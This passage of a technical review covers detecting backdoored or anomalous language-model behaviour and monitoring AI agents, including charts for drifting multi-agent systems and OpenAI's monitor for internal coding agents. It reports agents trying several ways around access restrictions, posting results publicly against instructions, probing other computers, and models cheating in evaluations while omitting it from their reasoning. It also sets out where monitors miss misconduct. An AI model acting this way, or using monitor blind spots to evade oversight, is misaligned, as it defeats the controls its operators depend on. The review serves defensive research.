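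The simplest features are the activations in a given layer. Johnston and colleagues also measured which parts of the network affect the answer using attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing part of the model's activations with their average would change its preference for "yes" over "no". A third set of features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The simplest score based on this list counts the features that are active in a test case but were never active in the trusted data.

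For most features, they compared the Mahalanobis distance from a single center with the local outlier factor, which compares an observation only with its neighbors. Let d(a, b) be the distance from an observation a to one of its k nearest neighbors b in the reference data, and let r(b) be the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbor. Then

density(a) = 1 / average over b of max[d(a, b), r(b)]

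LOF(a) = average over b of density(b) / density(a)

A value near 1 means that a's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors' surroundings. Suppose observations are typically 0.1 apart in one mode and 1 apart in another. A new observation 0.5 from its neighbors in the tighter mode has a factor of about 5, while one 1 from its neighbors in the looser mode has a factor of about 1. The method can therefore use one threshold for modes with different spreads, and nobody has to count or label the modes.

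These are online scores, meaning that the detector uses only trusted data before it scores a new case. An offline detector may also use the whole batch of test data, without labels for which cases are anomalous. Quantum entropy, the best offline score that Johnston and colleagues reported, first rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it.

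This helps when many anomalies resemble one another. Suppose there are 1,000 rescaled dimensions, and every anomaly lies 4 standard deviations from the normal center in the same direction. The Mahalanobis distance also includes ordinary variation in all the other directions, so its AUROC is only about 0.60. Distance along the anomalies' direction alone has an AUROC of 0.995. If half the test cases are anomalies, the test variance in that direction is 5, which makes the direction easy to find. If one case in a thousand is an anomaly, the variance is only 1.016, and other directions could easily have a larger variance by chance.

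According to EleutherAI, Bob's rule is plausibly a single anomalous mode with many examples, but collecting a batch might not help if every anomaly were of a new type.

### Results by model and task

The table gives the AUROC for quantum entropy (offline) and the local outlier factor (online), both computed from activations and combined across layers.

| Task | Mistral, offline | Llama, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, online |
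|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | 1.00 | – | 0.92 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| NLI | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
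| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Detection was nearly perfect in arithmetic and often close to chance elsewhere, especially with Llama. Llama never learned Bob's rule for SciQ or hemisphere, so there was no faulty reasoning to find, which explains part of the difference between the models. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases from their results, but Llama's offline mean of 0.79 matches the average of all ten tasks.

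Llama did learn the faulty rule for population and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly on those two tasks. Across those tasks plus addition, subtraction and multiplication, the offline means are 0.995 for Mistral and 0.865 for Llama. With only two models, the experiment can't show why Llama was harder to monitor.

Replacing activations with attribution patching features sometimes helped. On NLI with Mistral, it raised the local outlier factor's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.96, but on sentiment it lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.43. Someone with only normal data would not know which features to choose, and simply combining the two did not improve the average.

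### Detecting names or detecting reasoning

Johnston and colleagues compared the new datasets with the original ones, using Mistral's activations and the Mahalanobis distance. The extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and in many cases much worse. They took this as evidence that the original detectors had relied on the names, as they had suspected. But the extra names also made normal test cases less like the reference data, which could lower the AUROC even of a detector that had never relied on the name Alice.

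Even the new design does not rule out names as a cue. The models had seen all 32 names in training and had to learn which group each belonged to, so their activations may represent the group separately from the rule they then apply. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest that they do. Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for the two groups, yet the detectors separated the groups almost perfectly, so they must have relied on something other than a large change in the answers.

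Mistral's offline AUROC was 0.93 when the two rules gave the same answer and 0.96 when they gave different ones. This comparison also doesn't show whether the detector responds to faulty reasoning or to name groups. The name always determines the rule in these datasets, so a detector can get a perfect score in both cases by detecting either one.

A real anomaly may have no such label. The harmful behavior might depend on a subtle combination of circumstances or use much the same internal processing as normal behavior. The experiments also use simple faulty rules and one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about long answers or deliberate deception.

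### One Gaussian or several clusters

The local outlier factor allows for several clusters of normal activations, but it was only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance. Its mean AUROC was 0.846 against 0.816 with Mistral, and 0.762 against 0.741 with Llama. In EleutherAI's earlier report on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 0.871 against 0.846.

The two methods also tended to succeed on the same tasks and in the same layers, and their AUROCs across these combinations had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. However, these correlations compare overall performance, not the scores of individual cases. Two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.8 while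 missing different anomalies.

The similar results don't show that one Gaussian is enough for varied normal behavior, because each model had learned a single task and each detector's reference data came from that task alone. A general assistant might review code, translate a letter and answer a medical question. Johnston and colleagues did not test a baseline that covered several tasks, where a method that allows for clusters could help more.

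Labeling the tasks might not be enough to separate the modes. EleutherAI plotted the first layer's activations on the population task and found clear clusters that matched none of the known categories (true or false, easy or hard, normal or anomalous). Activations may therefore have unidentified modes even within one task.

### Comparing the effects of weight changes

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the probability of the model's original answer. If a new case and a trusted case rely on the same internal mechanism, the same changes should affect both. The method therefore treats a new case as anomalous if its average correlation with the trusted cases is low.

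An offline version had an AUROC of 1.0 on the Alice and Bob addition task. But this test used the original two names and no harder questions, and Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already solved the addition task under more difficult conditions.

A test with a less obvious trigger is more informative. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to give a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The online version of their method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on a small language model, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds.

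For image classifiers, they also tried a baseline that allows for several kinds of normal. It averages the correlations within each category of trusted images and keeps the highest average, so a normal image needs to resemble only one category. They rated the detectors on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalizes rejecting ordinary images. This baseline scored higher than averaging over all trusted images on CIFAR-10 (0.96 versus 0.93) but lower on traffic signs (0.90 versus 0.98).

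### Harmless conversations in a new language

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a single-Gaussian baseline on an unfamiliar kind of normal conversation. To a guard model, a classifier trained to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, they added the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those of safe training conversations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind.

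Adding the distance raised average recall on seven unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior from 38.8% to 44.8%. It also caused the monitor to flag 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a language new to the monitor. The guard model by itself had flagged none of them.

When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, the false-alarm rate in Swahili fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed at 44.8%. As in the chemical plant, someone had to confirm that the new mode was harmless. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall does not show whether the monitor can still detect misbehavior in that language.

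### A second model as the baseline

Instead of describing normal activations with one center or several, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second language model to predict them. The second model learns to reproduce the first one's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anomaly score for a new prompt x is

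s(x) = Σ ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖

where h and h′ are the two models' activations in a layer and the sum covers the layers. This is a conditional baseline, because the expected activations depend on the prompt. A recipe and a legal question can produce very different activations and both score low, without anyone assigning them to modes.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to respond to obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, using a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations. Prompts about Harry Potter averaged 6.1 standard deviations above the typical group, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise averaged 2.7. Neither group contained the exact trigger, but someone inspecting the highest scores could guess it. The signal was much weaker for suspected political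 censorship in a DeepSeek model, where prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored only 0.85 standard deviations above normal.

The second model can also differ from the first for harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that two models trained separately may refuse different requests, which raises the score on sensitive prompts even if nobody has tampered with either model. But if the hidden behavior is common in the ordinary prompts, the second model learns to reproduce it, and the behavior no longer raises the score.

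## Language-model agents whose normal behavior drifts

Most of the baselines so far came from reference data collected once, but an AI agent's normal behavior may change soon afterwards. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several causes, including new kinds of prompts, different users, changes to the documents a system searches and updates to the model. A monitor's operators can keep the old baseline and accept alarms about legitimate changes, or let the baseline follow recent behavior. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests both options on a group of agents that learn from one another.

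### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden when new behavior replaces the old all at once, for instance when a company switches its agents to a different language model. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out that researchers use "gradual drift" for two patterns. In one, old and new behavior occur side by side while the new becomes more common, as when users move one by one to a new booking tool. In the other, which the paper calls incremental drift, each change is so small that the drift is noticeable only over a long period. Drift is recurring when an earlier pattern comes back. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of holiday shopping.

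The 2010 overview argues that designing a method for adapting to drift requires assuming which kind of drift will occur. The table pairs each kind with a suitable remedy.

| Kind of drift | Suitable remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Detect the change and build a new baseline from later data | There is little new data at first |
| Gradual, with old and new side by side | Treat old and new behavior as separate modes | The new mode is rare at first |
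| Incremental | Update the baseline continuously | The baseline lags behind |
| Recurring | Store old baselines and reuse them | Someone must know which one applies |

*Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) likewise recommends continuous updating for gradual changes, and describes trigger-based methods that build a model from scratch after detecting a change. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes three approaches: reusing stored models for recurring drift, training a new model, and adjusting the existing one.

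Triggered retraining depends on some sign that the old model no longer fits. The Early Drift Detection Method, which Khan and Sadaoui describe, tracks how many cases pass between a classifier's successive errors. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and compares the total with its highest value so far. If the total falls below 95% of that value, the method starts saving recent cases. If it falls below 90%, the method retrains the classifier on those cases.

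Like most others, this method needs a label giving the correct answer for every case. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a later review, found very little research on drift without labels. Users of anomaly detectors seldom have labels. They can instead compare the distribution of new data with that of old data, but Khan and Sadaoui warn that this produces more false alarms. The comparison also doesn't show whether a change was legitimate.

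### Updating a baseline

Some changes are predictable from earlier readings. A tank that was warm three minutes ago is probably still warm. In 1988 Alwan and Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model to such data and charting the residuals, the differences between the readings and the model's predictions. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) still names this as one of the two main approaches to monitoring readings that depend on earlier ones. The simplest model of this kind is

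x(t) = m + a[x(t−1) − m] + e(t)

where m is the long-run mean, a is the share of the previous deviation that carries over, and e(t) is the residual.

Suppose a is 0.8 and the mean rises by three residual standard deviations. The first residual after the shift averages 3 standard deviations, so it has about a 50% chance of crossing a three-sigma limit. After that, the predictions already include most of the shift, so later residuals average only 0.6 standard deviations and each has less than a 1% chance of crossing. Vanhatalo (2015) likewise notes that a residual chart is more likely to detect a shift at the first point, but may take a long time to detect it if it misses that one. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) adds that residuals are harder for engineers to interpret than the original measurements.

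A moving window handles drift that nobody can model in advance. The program estimates the mean and standard deviation from only the latest w readings. A short window keeps up with drift but gives less certain limits. For independent Gaussian readings and three-sigma limits, a formula in Helm and colleagues' paper implies about one false alarm in 320 readings with a window of 200, and one in 115 with a window of 20.

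The program can also give old readings less and less weight instead of dropping them, as an EWMA does. At each step, it multiplies the old weights by a forgetting factor β slightly below 1 and gives the new reading a weight of 1 − β. At β = 0.99, a reading's weight halves every 69 steps. Recursive principal component analysis also updates the correlations between measurements and recalculates the components from them. Li, Yue and colleagues proposed two such algorithms in *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring* because slow, normal changes in a plant cause false alarms under a fixed model.

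Updating the model before scoring a new reading can suppress an alarm. Wang, Krüger and Irwin (2005), in *Process Fault Diagnosis Using Recursive Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, insist on scoring each new reading with the model from the previous step. Suppose β, the weight on the old mean, is 0.9, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A reading of 3.2 crosses a three-sigma limit. If the program updates the mean first, the mean rises to 0.32 and the reading is only 2.88 above it, so there is no alarm.

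Wang and colleagues tested recursive models on a simulated refinery unit that breaks heavy oils into lighter products. They added drifting signals to the simulation, then cut the catalyst flow by 1% after 950 minutes. Both T² and Q rose sharply. However, the fault was sudden, and sudden faults are the easiest to detect against a slowly moving baseline.

One-class detectors usually adapt by retraining. *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things* (2021) notes that a connected device may behave differently at weekends or after a software upgrade, and that retraining for every change can take a lot of resources. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) proposes a less demanding procedure that checks whether the detector's scores have shifted, then selects a small set of old and new examples that represents the shift, to avoid retraining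 on all the data.

Adapting a detector to drift doesn't always improve it much. *AnoShift* (2022) tested anomaly detectors on network traffic recorded over more than ten years. Accounting for the drift with basic distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, improved performance by 3%.

### Agents that exchange answers

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents and 50 questions. Forty of the questions, such as who wrote the Declaration of Independence, had fixed answers. The other ten had answers that changed over time, as today's weather does. Each of these ten answers had a 4% chance of being updated at each step.

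Each agent combined the language model GPT-4o-mini with a memory of questions and answers. At the start, each agent knew the answers to eight fixed questions and two changing ones, and no two agents knew the same ones. The simulation kept each agent's own two changing answers up to date, but an agent had to ask the others to learn anything else. At each step, it picked another agent at random and asked five questions, favoring questions it had not asked recently.

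Before answering, each agent retrieved the three most relevant entries in its memory. In one version, the agents ignored the age of an entry and stored a new answer only if they believed they didn't already have one. In the other, they stored every substantive answer and favored recent entries. Both versions became almost perfectly accurate on the fixed questions. On the changing questions, the accuracy of agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20%, no better than chance, while agents that updated their memories did much better.

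The drift in this simulation was therefore useful. Agents that had stopped changing would have been easier to monitor and worse at their job.

### From answers to one number

Control charts plot numbers, but Helm and colleagues had only text, so they first used another model to turn each answer into an embedding. If they asked an agent the same question several times in one step, they averaged the embeddings of its answers.

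They then measured how far apart any two agents were, or the same agent at two different times. For M questions, the distance is

D = (1/M) √[Σ ‖x(q) − x′(q)‖²]

where x(q) and x′(q) are the two average embeddings for question q. If the answers to one of 50 questions differ by a distance of 1 and all the others match, D is 0.02. If ten answers differ by that much, D is 0.063.

The researchers used multidimensional scaling to place each agent at each step on a line so that the gaps between positions matched these distances as closely as possible. To describe the whole group, they compared the five agents' positions at each pair of steps and used a similar technique to place the steps on a line. They charted each step's position on this second line. Two steps have similar positions if the group answered in similar ways at both.

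The number doesn't measure whether the answers were right. It could fall because the agents had learned about a change in the weather or because they had all started repeating a mistake. It also can't be used live in this form, because the calculation places all the steps at once, so each position depends partly on later data. Helm and colleagues suggest fixing the scale during a reference period and fitting new steps to it.

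### Fixed limits and moving limits

Helm and colleagues estimated the fixed chart's mean and standard deviation from steps 100 to 300 and kept its limits unchanged afterwards. They recalculated the moving chart's mean and standard deviation at every step from the previous 200 steps, so the two charts used almost the same amount of reference data.

As the agents kept learning, the tracked number drifted below the fixed mean and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. These were false alarms, because nothing was wrong with the agents. The moving limits moved down with the number, so it mostly stayed between them. The paper shows this in a plot of one system and doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either chart.

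The drifting machine from the first section shows how large the difference can be. Its readings have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises from 0 by 0.01 per step, so the mean reaches a fixed three-sigma limit after 300 steps. The readings in a 200-step window are about 100 steps old on average, so the moving baseline trails the true mean by about 1.

| Steps since drift began | True mean | Readings that raise an alarm, fixed limits | Mean of moving baseline | Readings that raise an alarm, moving limits |
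|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 200 | 2 | 16% | 1 | 0.7% |
| 300 | 3 | 50% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 600 | 6 | 99.9% | 5 | 0.7% |

The moving chart still raises more than twice as many false alarms as it would without drift, but the rate stops growing. The drift also raises the standard deviation of the readings inside the window to about 1.15, which widens the limits and partly offsets the lag. An estimate with a forgetting factor of 0.99 would trail the true mean by the same 100 steps.

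### How long a lasting shift stands out

Helm and colleagues prove that if the mean shifts suddenly and stays at its new level, a chart with a window of w steps can raise extra alarms only during the first w steps. From then on, the window contains only readings taken after the shift. The alarm rule depends on the gap between the latest reading and the window's mean, divided by the window's standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every reading leaves this ratio unchanged, so the alarm rate returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate, however large the shift was.

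In practice, the alarms may stop much sooner. While the window holds both old and new readings, a single baseline covers two modes, so the standard deviation grows, as the pooled standard deviation did for the machine with two settings. The table covers a lasting shift of four standard deviations with a 200-step window.

| Steps since the shift | Mean of baseline | Standard deviation of baseline | Chance that the next reading raises an alarm |
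|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | almost 0 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.3% |

After 50 steps, the chart raises alarms less often than it did before anything changed. Even a much larger shift would raise alarms for only about 20 steps, because a larger shift also increases the standard deviation, which widens the limits. Helm and colleagues state in a corollary that a large enough shift raises the alarm rate throughout the 200 steps, but their approximation leaves out this widening. An operator who ignores the first burst of alarms may therefore not get another.

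The program could exclude from the window any reading that raises an alarm. The shift would then continue to stand out, but so would a legitimate shift, and the alarm would stay on until someone reset the baseline.

A CUSUM adds up small deviations, but it doesn't avoid the problem if it measures them from a moving baseline. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation, and the chart measures deviations from a 200-step moving baseline and subtracts an allowance of 0.5 each time. Ignoring random variation, the sum reaches the usual limit of 5 after about 11 steps. If nobody resets it, it climbs to about 20 after 90 steps. By then the baseline has moved so close to the new mean that the deviations are smaller than the allowance, and the sum falls back to zero shortly before the window has filled with shifted readings. Helm and colleagues explain that the moving reference causes this, so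 any statistic built on it has the same limitation.

A CUSUM with a fixed reference accumulates evidence of legitimate drift too. With the drift of 0.01 per step in the earlier example, it would raise an alarm by around step 80, long before the mean reached a fixed three-sigma limit. The moving version would also raise repeated alarms about this drift, because readings settle above the window's mean by about 0.87 of its standard deviation, which exceeds the allowance of 0.5.

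### A conjectured tradeoff

A moving baseline can come to treat harmful changes as normal, along with legitimate ones. Helm and colleagues call the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline a learning-security tradeoff. They conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

Helm and colleagues have proved less than that. Their theorem covers charts with a fixed or a moving baseline, but it assumes that readings from normal operation are independent and all come from the same distribution. This excludes the legitimate drift that is the reason for using a moving baseline. They acknowledge that their own simulation violates this assumption, and they believe a weaker one would be enough. Other assumptions concern how changes in the agents' answers affect the tracked number, and they state these without deriving them from the agents'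 behavior.

The theorem also implies that a fixed chart is almost certain to raise an alarm if a legitimate shift exceeds its limit. For a single Gaussian reading, the chance is only slightly above 50% when the shift is barely past the limit, as at step 300 of the drift example, but that is still far too many false alarms. A fixed chart in this state is also of little use for detecting harm, because an alarm that is already on most of the time can't signal a new problem. The chemical rig had this problem before its operator approved the new modes.

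The conjecture is more plausible for some monitors than for others. A monitor that has only the agents' answers can't tell helpful changes from harmful ones if both alter the answers in the same way. But a monitor with a trustworthy weather report could check whether the agents' new answers about the weather were correct. Helm and colleagues expect the tradeoff to remain even for monitors that can observe activations, reasoning or tool calls, but call this an open question.

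The simulation is also far simpler than most real deployments. The agents used a single fixed prompt with instructions to return a stored answer or say they didn't know. They did not plan or use tools, and any agent could question any other. For the experiments that needed hundreds of runs, the researchers replaced the language model with a short program to save money. This proxy looks up the question in an agent's memory and returns the best stored answer, or "I don't know" if there is none.

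Accuracy followed nearly the same path with the proxy as with the language model, and the agents' positions changed in similar ways. That supports using the proxy to study how stored answers spread. But the proxy can't misread a question, rephrase an answer or draw a new conclusion from two old ones, so it is of little use for studying drift that comes from the language model itself.

Helm and colleagues also used the proxy to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. In several of the larger networks, the moving chart raised at most one alarm in 4,800 checks when all the agents behaved normally. The researchers took readings only every ten steps in these runs, so a 200-step window held about 20 of them. With so few readings, independent Gaussian data would have produced about 40 false alarms. This mismatch is another sign that the usual calculation does not describe these readings well.

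### A frozen reference and reviewed updates

One partial remedy is to compare behavior with both a moving reference and a frozen one. The moving reference shows whether behavior has changed recently, and the frozen one shows how far it has changed since someone last approved it. In Liu's simulation of leaking water tanks, the updated model stopped indicating a fault, but the distance from the original mode still indicated one.

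An operator can keep the frozen reference without getting an alarm for every reading by reviewing the agents only when the average of the latest 200 readings is three standard deviations from the frozen mean. If the operator finds nothing wrong, that average becomes the new frozen mean. With a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per step, the first review comes at about step 400 and the others follow every 300 steps, making nine reviews over 3,000 steps. A fixed three-sigma chart would raise about 2,700 alarms in the same period. The moving chart would add about 20 alarms of its own.

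By the ninth review, the frozen mean would have moved 27 standard deviations from where it began, although it moved no more than three at any single review. The operator should therefore compare the latest behavior with the first reference as well as the current one. Statistics can't determine how much total change is acceptable, since a group of agents may have learned a great deal in that time.

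Different questions could also have different baselines. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, the answers to 40 of the 50 questions should never change once the agents have learned them. A frozen reference would suit these questions if the reference period began after that learning. The other ten need a moving baseline or an outside source of correct answers. Helm and colleagues' chart combines all 50 questions into one number, so learning about the weather can hide a change in the answer to a historical question. But in real work, it is often unclear which answers should stay the same.

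A reviewer also needs to know what has changed, but the tracked number doesn't show this or identify which agent is responsible. The reviewer could read a small set of old and new examples, like the one that *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* selects for retraining, and compare the differences with known changes in the agents' tools, instructions or environment.

Xie suggests that after a sudden change, a company may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them from new data. In the meantime, it could switch off the affected feature, use another system or have people check the results. If the cause is a planned replacement of the language model, the company could ask the new model the monitor's questions in advance, so that some reference data is ready on the first day. Those answers would not, however, show how the new model behaves once its memory has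 filled with what it learns from users and other agents.

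## Rare harmful actions among millions of agent runs

Helm and colleagues' chart tracks a whole group of agents by their answers to fixed questions. A company that uses agents every day also wants to find the individual runs in which an agent did something harmful, which may be only a handful among millions. OpenAI looks for such runs among its internal coding agents, which can access some of the company's systems, including the code and documentation of the safeguards that restrict them.

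### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

The monitor is a language model. In March 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). After a session ends, the monitor reads the whole trajectory, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and severity level to anything suspicious. People then review only the suspicious cases, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

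The monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those were tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims of its own.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. If each conversation counts as one trajectory, at most one in 10,000 raised a moderate alert. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures, because Tarre does not give the share of alerts that were mistaken or the number at lower severity levels.

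Most of the baselines in earlier sections describe what usually happens. OpenAI's monitor checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's intent and the company's security and compliance rules, regardless of how common those actions are. It can therefore pass a run that uses an unfamiliar tool and raise an alert about a rule violation that occurs in thousands of other runs.

In one case, an agent ran into an access restriction and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its standing instructions had encouraged this. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Any agent with the old instructions had the same encouragement, so such attempts could have become common enough to be included in a baseline of normal behavior estimated from those runs.

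### Comparing each step with the request

A user's request rarely lists every step the user would allow. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to fill in the missing steps. The paper's program investigates prompt injections after they happen, partly by checking whether each of an agent's steps fits the request. To do this, it turns the request into a list of permitted tasks, then adds details from a knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending a file.

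In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a payroll spreadsheet if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. The agent is also allowed to find and read the spreadsheet, although the request mentions neither step. The program checks the action, target and conditions of each step. Deleting the spreadsheet is the wrong action, and emailing the summary to someone else is the wrong target. Sending the summary when the total is only $800,000 breaks a condition. A step is acceptable if it passes every relevant check for at least one permitted task.

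When Yao and colleagues had a language model compare the steps directly with the request, without the list, the program's success rate at finding where the malicious instruction had entered fell from 91% to 64%. They used a different language model from OpenAI's, so the drop may not apply to OpenAI's monitor, but any monitor of this kind has to interpret vague requests.

### How much the monitor missed

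OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misconduct its monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and it found others. But employees report only the misconduct they notice, which may also be the easiest for a monitor to detect.

Even a random sample of misconduct would have to be fairly large to estimate a monitor's miss rate precisely. If the monitor caught all of 20 randomly chosen cases, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The absence of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of such cases the monitor catches. If ten runs had involved scheming and the monitor had a 10% chance of catching each, there would be a 35% chance that it caught none.

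The monitor also did not cover a small share of the traffic, less than 0.1%, mainly in custom or local setups. That could be up to 10,000 of every 10 million runs, and agents in unusual setups may behave differently from the rest. OpenAI reported a perfect score for its latest monitor in a separate test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

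The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar monitor in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A language model read whole runs from cybersecurity tests and flagged actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task. Every AI model analysed attempted to cheat some of the time, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. AISI estimated the miss rate by comparing the monitor's results with cheating that people had found by hand, but those examples, like employee reports, include only what someone noticed.

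The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, so a monitor that relied on an agent's reasoning could miss many such runs. OpenAI's monitor also reads the tool calls, which record what the agent did. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### A more persistent model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model whose misconduct the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI noticed the problem during limited, monitored use by its staff, and paused access.

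In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the contest's instructions ask for public submissions, and the model posted its results publicly. The post was misconduct only because it broke OpenAI's instruction, so a baseline built from other contestants' entries, which are routinely public, would have classified it as normal.

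In other incidents, each step looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. It can pause a run and alert the user, who can let the run continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs.

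To test these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers without a good reason. The model may act differently in a replay than it did the first time. The situations also came from misconduct OpenAI already knew about, so the test could not measure how well the safeguards would catch misconduct it had not yet seen.

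OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is difficult in long runs because false alarms add up, as they do with yearly tests of doctors. If each action independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt about 10% of harmless runs with 1,000 actions.

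### False alarms among ten million runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 are harmful. A detector has a recall of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 0.89%, the rate that Skynet achieved on 562 normal runs. The expected numbers of alarms are

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.0089 ≈ 89,000

true alarms = 100 × 0.89 = 89

Only about one alarm in 1,000 comes from a harmful run. A run that raises an alarm is about 100 times as likely to be harmful as a run chosen at random, but only one run in 100,000 is harmful. Checking every alarm at five minutes each would take about 7,400 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

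If π is the share of runs that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr/[πr + (1 − π)f]

For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate f must equal πr/(1 − π), which here is about 9 in a million, a thousand times lower than the current 0.89%. Improving recall would barely help, because catching every harmful run would add only 11 true alarms and leave the 89,000 false ones.

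The table shows how the precision changes with the false-alarm rate if the recall stays at 89%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89% | 89,000 | 89 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 89 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 89 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 89 | 90% |

In practice, a stricter threshold also lowers recall. Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful runs follow the same curve shifted 3.6 higher. The detector in the example then has a threshold of 2.37 and an AUROC of 0.995. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 4.7, and the detector would catch only about 14 of the 100 harmful runs.

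A small test cannot show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 9 in a million. Even if none of 562 normal runs had raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 9 in a million, the company would need about 337,000 normal runs without a false alarm. Someone would also have to confirm that the runs were normal.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a language model read every flagged run, rejected 99% of the harmless ones and kept 90% of the harmful ones, about 890 false alarms and 80 true ones would remain. But the model would have to achieve these rates on runs that already look suspicious, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

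### Rare runs and harmful runs

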